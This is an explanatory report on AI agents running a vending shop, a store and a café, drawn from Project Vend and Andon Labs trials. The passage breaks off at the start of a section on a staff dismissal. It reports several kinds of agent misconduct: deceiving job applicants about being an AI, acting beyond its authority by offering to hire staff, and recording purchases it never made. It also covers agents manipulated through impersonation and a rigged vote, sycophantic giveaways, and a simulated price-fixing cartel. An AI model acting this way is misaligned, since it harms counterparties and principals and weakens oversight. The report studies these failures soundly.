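# AI agents running parts of the real economy: which roles they could hold first, and what could go wrong

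## What it means for an AI to run part of a business

For about a month, one of the AI company Anthropic's Claude models managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic ran the trial with Andon Labs, a firm that tests how AI systems behave when they take charge of a business. In June 2025, Anthropic wrote in *Project Vend* that the trial had taught it about a "not-too-distant future" in which AI models run things in the real economy by themselves.

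The remark came from a company that sells such models, and the shop lost money. Still, the remark is worth taking seriously, because within about a year Andon Labs had AI systems managing a store and a café with human employees, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). But its meaning is less clear than it seems. If a model picks the snacks and a person pays for them, who is running the shop? Which parts of a business could an AI run, under whose control, and what would happen if thousands of firms handed over the same parts? We need to define a few terms before we can use evidence to answer these questions.

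### Agents, scaffolds and context windows

A language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that takes in text and produces text in reply. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools (email, payments, a browser) that chooses and takes a series of actions toward a goal. There is no agreed definition of an agent, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges, but the working definitions are similar. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, emphasizes a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. A system that emails a supplier, reads the reply, finds that the price has gone up and writes to a second supplier is an agent, while a chatbot that only drafts the first email is not.

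Words like "plans" and "chooses" are shorthand here. Reid and colleagues use "plans" to mean only that the system produces outputs people would associate with planning if a human had produced them, and they make no claim about understanding or intent.

A scaffold is the set of prompts, tools, notes and procedures that developers build around a model so that it can do a job. It turns the model's text into a sent email, for example, and brings back the reply. Reid and colleagues reserve "harness" for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the added tools and memory, while *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) calls everything around the model a harness. Here, "scaffold" covers both the software and the additions. In the office shop, the scaffold included a web search tool, an email tool, a place to keep notes, a channel for talking with customers and control over the prices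 at checkout. It also included written instructions telling the model that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

A poor result in a trial may come from the model or from the scaffold around it. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* reports experiments that kept the model fixed and changed the guidance and control around it. One such change, a procedure called stop-and-report, raised average scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, by 1.37 to 7.29 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings. Business trials seldom isolate changes this way. For the second phase of its shop, Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the later improvement.

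The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. A month of messages, orders and balances from even a tiny shop exceeds it, so the office agent needed tools for keeping notes. If a fact has dropped out of the window and the agent does not look it up, the agent makes its next decision without it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies, reports that agents sometimes gave customers false information about their orders for this reason.

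### Roles, principals and counterparties

A role is a continuing responsibility with authority over money, goods or people, such as keeping a shop in stock. Finding a supplier of Dutch chocolate milk is a task, because it ends with a result that somebody can check. When an agent holds a role, a price it gets wrong on Monday can still be on the shelf on Friday, and by then the agent may have reordered stock based on that price.

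Much of what researchers know about agents concerns tasks. The time horizon, for example, measures a model's ability by the length of task it can complete. In observed use, agents work for even shorter stretches. Anthropic found that its programming agent, Claude Code, worked for a median of around 45 seconds before it stopped or a user interrupted it. The 99.9th percentile had just passed 45 minutes in early January 2026. The shop trial, by contrast, ran for about a month. The comparison is loose because a shopkeeping agent also works in short bursts, but a shop owner may not look at the result between bursts, as a programmer usually does.

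The principal is the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts. The counterparty is whoever is on the other side of a deal, such as a customer, a supplier, a worker or perhaps another agent. Writing on AI often speaks of "the user" instead, which in commerce can confuse the two. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines the user as whoever issues the initial request for the agent's services. A customer who messages a shop's agent to ask for a discount is a counterparty but seems to fit that definition too. An agent that serves customers as if they were its principal will agree to deals that hurt the shop.

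### Four grades of autonomy

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces engineers' long-standing practice of grading automation to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment, and cites the levels of driving automation as a scale now used as a basis for regulation. Four grades are enough for business roles: the agent may advise, act after human approval, act while humans review and can step in, or act with no human decision-maker. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses a similar set of four.

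Suppose a shop is running low on soft drinks and its agent has found a wholesaler with a good price on twenty cases.

| Grade | Who decides | Who pays | Who can stop the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent advises | The shopkeeper, who reads the suggestion and places the order | The shop | The shopkeeper, by doing nothing |
| Agent acts after human approval | The agent prepares the order; the shopkeeper says yes or no | The shop, after the yes | The shopkeeper, before any money moves |
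| Agent acts while humans review and can step in | The agent | The shop, through a card or account the agent can use | The shopkeeper, on noticing in time to cancel or return the goods |
| Agent acts with no human decision-maker | The agent | The shop, in the same way | Nobody, for this order; the owner can only switch the agent off or block the card |

The payment column barely changes because the principal's money is at stake at every grade, whether a person or the agent makes the choice. The effect of the principal's silence does change between the second row and the third. A shopkeeper who is too busy, ill or inattentive to respond gets no soft drinks under the first two grades, but gets twenty cases under the last two, or two hundred if the agent has made a mistake.

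Approval is a weaker safeguard than the table suggests. Feng and colleagues warn of rubber-stamping, where disengaged people approve things without care. An owner who clicks "yes" fifty times a day is nominally using the second grade but is operating close to the third. Review is also limited by people's attention. With only seven machines, Andon Labs could still read almost every customer conversation by hand, but it could not read everything the agents wrote to themselves and to each other, so it used other language models to monitor the agents.

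Feng and colleagues use a five-level scale based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. "Approver" could confuse readers who know the other scheme, because here it means the second-highest level of autonomy, where the agent works alone and asks the user only when it is stuck or an action is consequential. At the top level, the user can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. They think the risks of building agents at this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases, with exceptions such as closed simulations or work so complex that human intervention makes it worse.

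They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. An owner can keep a very able agent at the first grade, or let a mediocre one run unsupervised if the job is simple enough. Data from Claude Code partly support this. By default, the product asks for approval of every action. Anthropic found that new users switched on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This looks like people moving from the second grade to the third while using the same product, and Anthropic interprets it that way. Some of the extra interruptions may instead occur because experienced users probably hand over harder work, which draws more interruptions from everyone.

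The same study sampled 998,481 actions that agents took through Anthropic's public interface for developers. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures are uncertain because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic could not see how its customers supervised their agents further down the line. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, while e-commerce, sales and finance made up a few percent each, so the figures largely reflect programmers supervising coding tools and are limited evidence about agents running shops.

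### What is new

Software has made economic decisions for decades. Trading programs buy and sell shares, pricing software adjusts airline fares, and automated systems bid for advertising space while a web page loads. Nobody approves each trade or bid, so much of this software already works at the third grade or near the fourth. The loop is not new either. Reid and colleagues note that chess engines, self-driving cars and rule-based automation all have one.

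The older systems are narrower than AI agents. A pricing program takes in figures that its designers chose beforehand and outputs a price. It cannot write to a supplier, interview a cashier, or respond to a customer's pleas.

A single language-model agent can handle all of those functions. The office agent chose the stock, set the prices, wrote to wholesalers and answered customers, using a general-purpose model that had not been trained to run a shop. Andon Labs later opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store where an agent named Luna also handles staffing. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) lists hiring, inventory, pricing, customers and vendors among Luna's duties. Several agents can also share the work. Lichtenberg describes operations in which a lead agent directs others that handle procurement, customer messages and logistics.

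A broad role is easy to set up because the owner can describe the job in ordinary sentences, but its limits are less precise. The instructions for the office shop gave rough figures for how much the machine and the storeroom could hold, then told the model not to order "excessively" more than that. The model had to judge what counted as excessive, whereas a conventional stock program would have enforced a fixed limit.

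When one agent handles many parts of a business, it also connects functions that used to be separate. Customers of the office shop persuaded the agent over chat to give them discount codes. In a firm where one program sets prices and another answers customers, chat messages can't affect prices unless somebody connects the two programs.

### What "run by AI" can mean

These businesses are often described as run entirely by AI. Good Morning America used the title *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. *Andon Labs*, a profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, describes the company's product as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". According to Lichtenberg, co-founder Lukas Petersson says the businesses have zero human "decision-makers". However, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and scales, states that fully autonomous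 agents are not yet in operation.

The store managed by Luna, an AI, can be cited as evidence both that an AI runs the business and that people do. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff. But Andon Labs signed the three-year lease, supplied $100,000 and a corporate card, and legally employs everyone who works there. Human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves.

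A post in *On Running a Real Business*, published under the name of the agent, Luna, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and that "the Board" is called in when a tool breaks or a strategic question comes up. The post responds to a request for logs separating human decisions from AI ones, but it gives only examples. The agent wrote this account of its own independence, and nobody outside appears to have checked it. It is still useful as a rough guide to which matters go to the humans.

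The grades are therefore best applied to single decisions. If the post is accurate, Luna's orders of tinned fish and greeting cards fall under the third grade, because the agent bought the goods and the lab could have intervened. The store's first dismissal of a worker, in August 2026, was close to the first grade. The Next Web reports that the lab prompted Luna to look up its own attendance policy and assess the worker against it; Luna then recommended parting ways, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna could not sign the store's lease.

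The same difficulty affects how to read the vending machines' accounts. Andon Labs writes that its agents "make all business decisions", but in the same document it reports that human reviewers stopped an email to a university, that staff handled refunds by hand, and that the team made "regular intervention". Even with this help, no agent made a meaningful profit. The results reflect the work of both the agents and the staff, and would probably have been worse without the staff.

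## How an AI agent runs a shop: Anthropic's Project Vend

Anthropic published enough detail about its office shop for an outsider to trace who did what in each order. The first phase ran from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Vedomosti. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the staff nicknamed it Claudius.

Andon Labs built the first version in about three days. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview, founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund explain that they reused nearly all the code from Vending-Bench, their simulated vending business, and replaced the simulated sales with real ones. They expected the agent to track which snacks sold, restock those and try a few new ones. Anthropic's employees instead used it as a personal shopper, asking for whatever they wanted on Slack, a workplace chat program.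 The founders hadn't planned for special orders, so the software around the agent was designed for a somewhat different job.

### One order, step by step

The most famous special order was a tungsten cube, a novelty item that weighs about a kilogram at an inch and a half across. One employee asked for a cube as a joke, and others followed. To fill such an order, the agent had to complete a loop of seven steps, and nearly every step went wrong at some point.

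The loop starts when a request arrives and the agent decides whether to act on it. Petersson wanted the agent to think like an entrepreneur, who might stock an odd item once five other people had asked for it. He said it just got people what they asked for, as an assistant would. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online in the US, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

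Next, the agent searches for suppliers. This step worked best. When asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, the agent quickly found two sellers of Dutch products.

The agent priced its goods badly. It quoted prices for metal cubes without doing any research, and so sold them for less than they cost. Vedomosti partly blames the designers, because the agent had no inventory system in which to look up what it had paid. But missing data can't explain its other mistakes. It raised a price in response to high demand only once in the month, when it increased the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95. It also charged $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

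It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them observed that about 99% of its customers were Anthropic employees, the agent called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would get rid of discount codes. Within days it was offering them again.

To order stock, the agent could write emails to wholesalers, but it could not pay them. Its email tool was not connected to the outside world. Andon Labs received the messages and played the wholesaler without telling the agent. Vedomosti reports that the agent tried several times to make deals that would have been illegal in the US, which suggests that this precaution was sensible. The shop's net worth fell most steeply after the agent bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them at a loss.

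People from Andon Labs brought the goods to the office and filled the fridge, for an hourly fee. On the afternoon of 31 March, the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

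Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and the agent tried to send a string of emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting with security that never happened, in which it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It repeated this story to the staff and went back to normal. The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, another podcast with the founders, gives the episode's length as 36 hours. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, but mentions that the setup deceived the agent in places, for example by telling it that it was using email when it was using Slack.

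Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app, and for a time the agent told them to send money to an account it had made up. The fridge had no lock, and the agent couldn't tell whether somebody had taken a drink without paying.

Finally, the agent writes notes, such as balances and projected cash flow, because the shop's whole history won't fit in its context window. The return of the discount codes looks like a failure at this step, though Anthropic does not trace it to a particular missing note and says only that learning and memory were substantial challenges. The agent can also write false notes. In 2026, Lichtenberg and about 25 colleagues at Fortune tested Vendo, a sister agent from Andon Labs, by asking it to buy supplies for a conference. Faced with dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made, then ordered everything in a rush the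 night before. A false entry can do more damage than a missing one, because an agent that finds no record may check whether it placed the order.

### What Anthropic changed

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, in which the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also rewrote the agent's instructions and made several additions to its scaffold.

| Change | Effect in the shop |
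|---|---|
| Software for customer records | The agent could track customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders |
| Purchase costs always visible in the inventory | Less risk of selling below cost |
| A web browser | The agent could check prices and delivery terms on websites and compare suppliers |
| Payment links | The agent could collect the money before it ordered the goods |
| Compulsory price and delivery checks before a quote | Higher prices and longer promised waits, both more realistic |
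| A second agent as "CEO" | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times the refunds and twice the store credits |
| A merchandise agent, "Clothius" | A decent profit on many custom products, including some tungsten cubes |

A single agent had been switching between as many as ten Slack conversations, each about a different order. Backlund says Andon Labs also split the agent into parallel branches, each of which handled one conversation and shared a little memory with the others.

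Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the shop added a second machine in San Francisco and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic doesn't give separate figures for each new tool, so the top half of the table mostly describes what each one made possible.

Anthropic singles out the compulsory checks as one of the changes that mattered most. In the first phase, the agent already had a search tool and could have looked up the price of tungsten before quoting one, but it didn't do so reliably. The new instructions made it look up the price and delivery time before answering the customer. Following steps in the right order is much easier for a language model than having better commercial instincts.

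Anthropic compares the checks to bureaucracy, which gives a workplace a kind of institutional memory. The comparison suits an agent with a limited context window, because a lesson from a bad sale in March may be out of the agent's context by April, while a rule in its standing instructions remains. But people have to write those rules, and they write them for mistakes they have already seen.

The merchandise agent also did well. Its best-selling custom product was an Anthropic-branded stress ball. The agent sold hats with the shop's logo very cheaply, and Anthropic could not work out why. Anthropic thinks it helped that the two agents had clearly separate jobs, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. The tungsten cubes were profitable partly because Andon Labs bought a laser etcher and began engraving them itself.

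### A supervisor with the same weaknesses

The "CEO" was a second agent, named Seymour Cash, built on the same model as Claudius. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it. In one message, Seymour Cash required CEO approval for all financial decisions and banned prices with a margin under 50%. It also reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

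Discounts fell 80% under Seymour Cash, but it still approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. It refused more than a hundred, so it must have approved more than 800. Much of the generosity shifted from discounts to refunds, which tripled. A full refund on a $20 item costs the shop $20, while a 25% discount costs it $5. Anthropic concedes that the shop may have started to make money despite having Seymour Cash as CEO.

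Even the fall in discounts may not be due to the CEO. Anthropic also credits the better instructions Claudius received, and says its employees had begun to tire of haggling.

The supervisor, Seymour Cash, added little. In a typical exchange, as Backlund describes it, Seymour Cash would start out strict about margins, Claudius would reply that this customer was in a difficult situation and deserved a discount, and Seymour Cash would agree to an exception. After enough of these exchanges, the two held the same view. Petersson hypothesizes that both models remain helpful assistants whatever their instructions say. In his view, as they talk for hours, their own messages fill the context window and crowd out everything external, and they revert to their trained character. Some nights the agents sent each other capital letters and emojis about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic eventually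 stopped this with more forceful instructions.

Even if the agents never chatted, there would be a simpler problem, which is that a reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent it reviews. Suppose Claudius lets through one bad deal in ten. If a reviewer also misses one in ten, but for unrelated reasons, only one bad deal in a hundred gets past both. If it misses the same ones as Claudius, one in ten still gets through and the shop has paid for two agents. Seymour Cash was probably closer to the second case. Anthropic acknowledges that it shared many of Claudius's blind spots, and in Backlund's example it also heard about the customer's situation from Claudius.

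In one case, an Anthropic engineer asked whether the shop would agree to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed now. Seymour Cash responded enthusiastically and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260, with the two sides settling the difference once the January price was known. This was a futures contract, which the US Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans for onions. Neither agent noticed the problem until another employee pointed it out, and Seymour Cash then cancelled the deal.

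Many human managers have never heard of the Onion Futures Act, but a cautious one might have asked why a snack shop was betting on the price of onions. The compulsory checks would not have caught the legal problem, because they covered prices and delivery times, not whether a deal was legal.

In another case, an employee reported seeing people take items from the fridge without paying. Claudius first asked what they had taken so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, though it had no way to identify them. Then it tried to hire the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour. Someone pointed out that it had no authority to hire anybody and that the wage was well below California's minimum. Claudius backed off and added that its supervisor, the CEO, would have needed to approve the hire anyway, though Claudius had not consulted the CEO.

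The agents' chain of command was open to manipulation. Before the CEO agent started, Claudius held a vote among Anthropic's staff on what to call it. In Anthropic's account, an employee named Mihir proposed "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted a colleague's claim, made without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to take the position back from him.

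Petersson remembers the vote differently. In his version, someone persuaded Claudius that Apple's chief executive had approved a proposal on behalf of every Apple employee, so Claudius counted 164,000 votes for it. Another person then told Claudius that the vote was about who should be CEO, got his friends to support him, won, and resigned the next day. The accounts disagree on whether Claudius confused the question on its own or because a customer misled it, and on how the human CEO left office. In both accounts, Claudius relied on the claims of someone with an interest in the result when it counted votes.

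### Missing tools or too much helpfulness

Anthropic offers two explanations for these failures. The agent may have lacked the scaffolding it needed, meaning the software around the model, or it may have been too eager to please customers because Anthropic had trained the model to be a helpful assistant. A firm can fix the first problem with better software, but for the second it may have to wait for a different model.

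The scaffold explanation fits the cube sales well. An agent that cannot see what it paid for a cube will sometimes sell it too cheaply. The shop did much better in the second phase, when the agent could see its costs and checked prices before each quote, though the newer models may also have contributed.

Weak scaffolding explains the discounts less well. A customer had given the agent all the information it needed about the 25% discount, and in the second phase, with far better tools, the agents still granted most requests for leniency. Evidence from other shops also favours the training explanation. By August 2025, Andon Labs had used six different models in its seven office vending machines, and found all its agents "very sycophantic". One offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 during a "happy hour", and ended up having promised goods worth about $493,000 against $40 of revenue. It ran on Claude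 Sonnet 4, the model Anthropic used at the start of its second phase. But all these machines used a scaffold from the same small firm, so the comparison can't fully separate the two explanations.

The explanations overlap. In its first report, Anthropic suggested that stronger instructions could offset the model's eagerness to please, which would address a training problem by changing the scaffold. That was partly right, since better instructions did reduce the unwise discounts. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal also helped counter this eagerness, at least for a while, when the reminder came from its employees or well-meaning customers. Reminders from people seem to have worked better than those from Seymour Cash.

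Some of the failures don't fit either explanation. An assistant too eager to please would have rushed to find the Irn-Bru, especially for $100, and the agent had a search tool that could have found it. Eagerness to please also doesn't explain why it ignored the customer who complained about the Coke Zero, and nobody was asking it to be human. These failures look more like bad judgement, or like a model losing track of the facts over a long run. Andon Labs similarly attributes the Cybertruck incident to a lack of general reasoning on top of the sycophancy.

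Anthropic's later *Project Swap* (2026) provides modest support for the training explanation. Agents traded books on behalf of employees, and Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model made more difference to how well an agent negotiated than its instructions did. The support is only modest because swapping books is a much narrower job than running a shop, and Anthropic varied the instructions but not the tools.

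The eagerness to please may also be temporary. The founders told Latent Space that newer models behave less like assistants. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how the later Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel in a simulated vending business.

### Who could spend the money

In both phases at Anthropic, Claudius could spend the shop's money only through a person. In the first, its orders went to Andon Labs. In the second, Anthropic gave it a browser but deliberately withheld a payment interface, so that it had to check with a human before every purchase. Claudius worked at the third of the four grades when it set prices and at the second when it bought stock.

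This arrangement prevented some serious losses. At one of the office machines, customers set up a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and convinced the agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a human still handled the final step. But approving purchases did little for the shop's profits. Humans also handled the tungsten orders, and the shop still lost money on them because nobody had to approve the agent's selling price for the cubes.

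The limits have since loosened. The version of the agent that Anthropic lent to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom at first needed human approval for purchases, but could later make single purchases of up to $80 without it, according to Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, an Israeli edition of the Journal's report. By the 2026 interview with Latent Space, the office agents could use a computer to shop on Amazon. Seymour Cash once ordered Claudius not to buy an item, but Claudius was already at the checkout and didn't read the message until after the purchase.

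In the same interview, Backlund says that Claudius now quotes better prices, so it needs a strict supervisor less than before. Seymour Cash now runs new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handles daily requests. If Backlund is right, Seymour Cash became useful when it stopped supervising and got its own job, which the merchandise agent had from the start.

Petersson went further in June 2026, telling Lichtenberg that the vending machine was doing so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and that he doubts humans could do much better now. He sells this technology and gave no figures. His timing is also hard to reconcile with earlier reports. Six months after the March 2025 opening was September, and in late August his own firm reported that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit. Even if he meant December, Anthropic wrote that month that the agents still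 needed a great deal of human support.

Anthropic argued after the first phase that an AI manager doesn't have to be perfect for firms to adopt it, as long as it is competitive with a human at a lower cost. That standard is reasonable, but we can't tell from Project Vend whether the shop meets it, because neither of Anthropic's reports gives the cost of the hours people spent getting the agents out of bad deals.

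Anthropic's retail product gives an AI agent less authority than Project Vend did. In September 2026 the company released a blueprint that merchants can use to build agents on Claude. CNA's *Anthropic launches AI agent blueprints for retailers ahead of holiday shopping season* reports that these agents suggest stock, prices and marketing campaigns but do not complete purchases.

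## AI managers of a real store and café with human staff

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, each with an AI manager and human staff. The agent in Anthropic's office had no premises of its own and no employees to manage. Andon Labs' founders say they don't want a chain of AI-run shops. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), they say they "believe this future is coming regardless". According to Moneywise, co-founder Axel Backlund says they mainly want to show that AI can hire and manage people, so that the public can form an opinion about it.

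### Andon Market

Andon Market sells books, candles, board games and tote bags in Cow Hollow, an upscale part of San Francisco. Andon Labs obtained the permits and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Andon Labs gave Luna a phone line, an email account and access to the shop's security cameras, along with the $100,000 and the corporate card, and told it to make a profit.

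Luna got a lot done. For example, it found decorators through the review site Yelp, briefed them by phone, paid them and left a review. But it also made mistakes few human managers would. The Next Web reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on the shop floor. It also tried to hire a painter based in Afghanistan to paint the storefront.

The Next Web reports that Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Andon Labs says Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 when it dealt with the dismissal described below. Both may be right, because co-founder Lukas Petersson said in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that the firm would switch to newer models as they came out. Switching is sensible for a shop, but it complicates the experiment because the manager in August may not be the same model as the manager in April.

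One failure had more to do with how Andon Labs had set up the shop than with Luna's judgement. Customers order by talking to Luna on a telephone, and nobody had authorised the attendant to take cash or cards, so sales stopped when Luna was offline. Two doctors who tried to buy mugs during an outage in June had to arrange the purchase by email. It took about two weeks, Luna never answered some of the emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

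By late April the shop had lost about $13,000, according to Bzh.life's summary. Six days after Bloomberg's report, however, Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss!* (2026) described Luna as "reportedly profitable". Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders correctly thought unlikely. By mid-August the shop had $61,186 left in the bank, according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*, which draws on a report in Time magazine. The shop was down $38,814 after about five months.

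It is unclear whether the rent, $37,500 for five months, comes out of Luna's budget. If it does, rent accounts for almost all of the fall in the balance, and the shop's sales have roughly covered everything else, including setup costs. If Andon Labs pays the rent separately, the business has lost about twice as much as the balance suggests.

Luna also calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. This looks optimistic if it means sales and includes the rent. The opening hours on Andon Market's website add up to 56 a week. After rent, $500 a day would leave about $32 for each of those hours to pay at least one attendant and buy the goods. The local news site SFGATE visited in September, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarizes SFGATE's findings in its headline as no customers, nothing useful, and fast losses.

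### The Stockholm café

An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages the café. It started with a little over $21,000 in mid-April. Within about a month it had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. If the revenue went back into the same account, Mona had spent nearly $22,000.

Mona handled the opening well. It arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, wrote the menu and opened accounts with wholesalers for bread and pastries. It did worse at daily ordering. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of staff.

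The Atlanta Journal-Constitution attributes much of Mona's spending to one-time setup costs. This is more plausible than the suggestion in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) that Mona spent over three quarters of its budget on needless supplies. Landymore's figure is hard to believe, even though Mona bought 3,000 gloves.

Hanna Petersson, of Andon Labs' technical staff, blames the ordering errors on the context window. She says that once an old order drops out of it, Mona "completely forgets" having placed it. This would explain duplicate purchases, but not every error. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of an order of 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. Lost order history is an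 unlikely cause here, because this happened in the first week of inventory, when Mona had placed few orders.

Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. This doesn't look like forgetfulness either, since Mona had noticed a real problem but chosen an obviously unsuitable remedy. Better notes might prevent a second order of napkins, but the decisions about eggs and tomatoes required practical knowledge of kitchens, which the baristas had in both cases.

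Mona's schedule may add to these problems. According to Business Today, it wakes in cycles of roughly 30 minutes, goes through its tasks and emails, and then goes dormant. It can order bread for the next day on this schedule, but it will usually be dormant when the bread runs out.

The café served 50 to 80 customers a day in its first week, according to Newsbeast's *Καφετέρια στη Στοκχόλμη λειτουργεί με μάνατζερ την… τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek version of a report by the news agency AFP. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November it was logging fewer than 10 purchases on most days. Customers and purchases are different measures, since one customer can make several purchases and a group can share one, but the fall is far too large to be explained by that difference.

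### Hiring, rotas and cameras

Luna advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them jobs after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience, which is a defensible reason.

Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. Its stated reason was that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse people and put off good candidates. When one applicant apologised for not being able to see the interviewer's face because the camera seemed to be off, Luna replied that it was an AI and didn't have a face. According to Moneywise, Felix Johnson, one of the first two hires, said that he had been wary because of AI job scams and came away impressed and "a little jarred".

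Luna's reasoning is more worrying than the toilet covers because it is commercially sound. An employer that wants good applicants gains by leaving out a fact that would put them off. Andon Labs had asked Luna to make a profit, and nothing in that instruction protected the applicants, who were counterparties.

Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista in Stockholm, saw Mona's advertisement on 1 April and thought it was a joke. He got the job after a 30-minute interview with the agent.

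Both agents have been poor at scheduling. The day after the San Francisco shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. It also scheduled too few people for the weekend peak, then corrected this after talking with the team. When Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs sort out the worker's pay. Mona messages its staff late at night and sometimes mishandles leave, Grzelczak told AFP. An agent doesn't keep working hours, so it has no reason to avoid late messages unless somebody writes a rule about quiet hours.

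Still, Grzelczak calls Mona a surprisingly good boss in Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*. He says it communicates well and lets him speak his mind and add his own items to the menu, and he prefers the job to his earlier jobs at other cafés. He also built a "wall of shame" behind the counter for Mona's unwanted purchases, including ten litres of oil and nine litres of canned coconut milk. Few bosses would put up with that, and he may have more freedom because Mona knows so little about what happens in the café.

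In San Francisco, Luna has more ways to check on its staff. It can view the shop's security cameras and ask employees on Slack for photographs of the shop. One afternoon an employee working alone wrote that they were heading out and would be back soon. Luna told them to stop and turn around, then checked the front-door camera, found the shop empty with the door open, and reported the incident to "the Board", its name for the people at Andon Labs. A human manager might have responded just as sharply, but Luna had let the same employee open the shop late for months without a warning.

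### The dismissal

The dismissal took place in July. Time reported it on 14 August in Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026), and other outlets followed with headlines such as The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Andon Labs used similar language when it announced that "an AI boss has fired a human employee". According to the logs, however, the process was slow, and people prompted nearly every step.

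Earlier in the trial, Andon Labs had asked Luna whether the store had basic rules for its employees. The store had none, and Luna immediately wrote a full handbook. According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after a warning could lead to reduced hours or dismissal. The handbook then disappeared from Luna's working memory.

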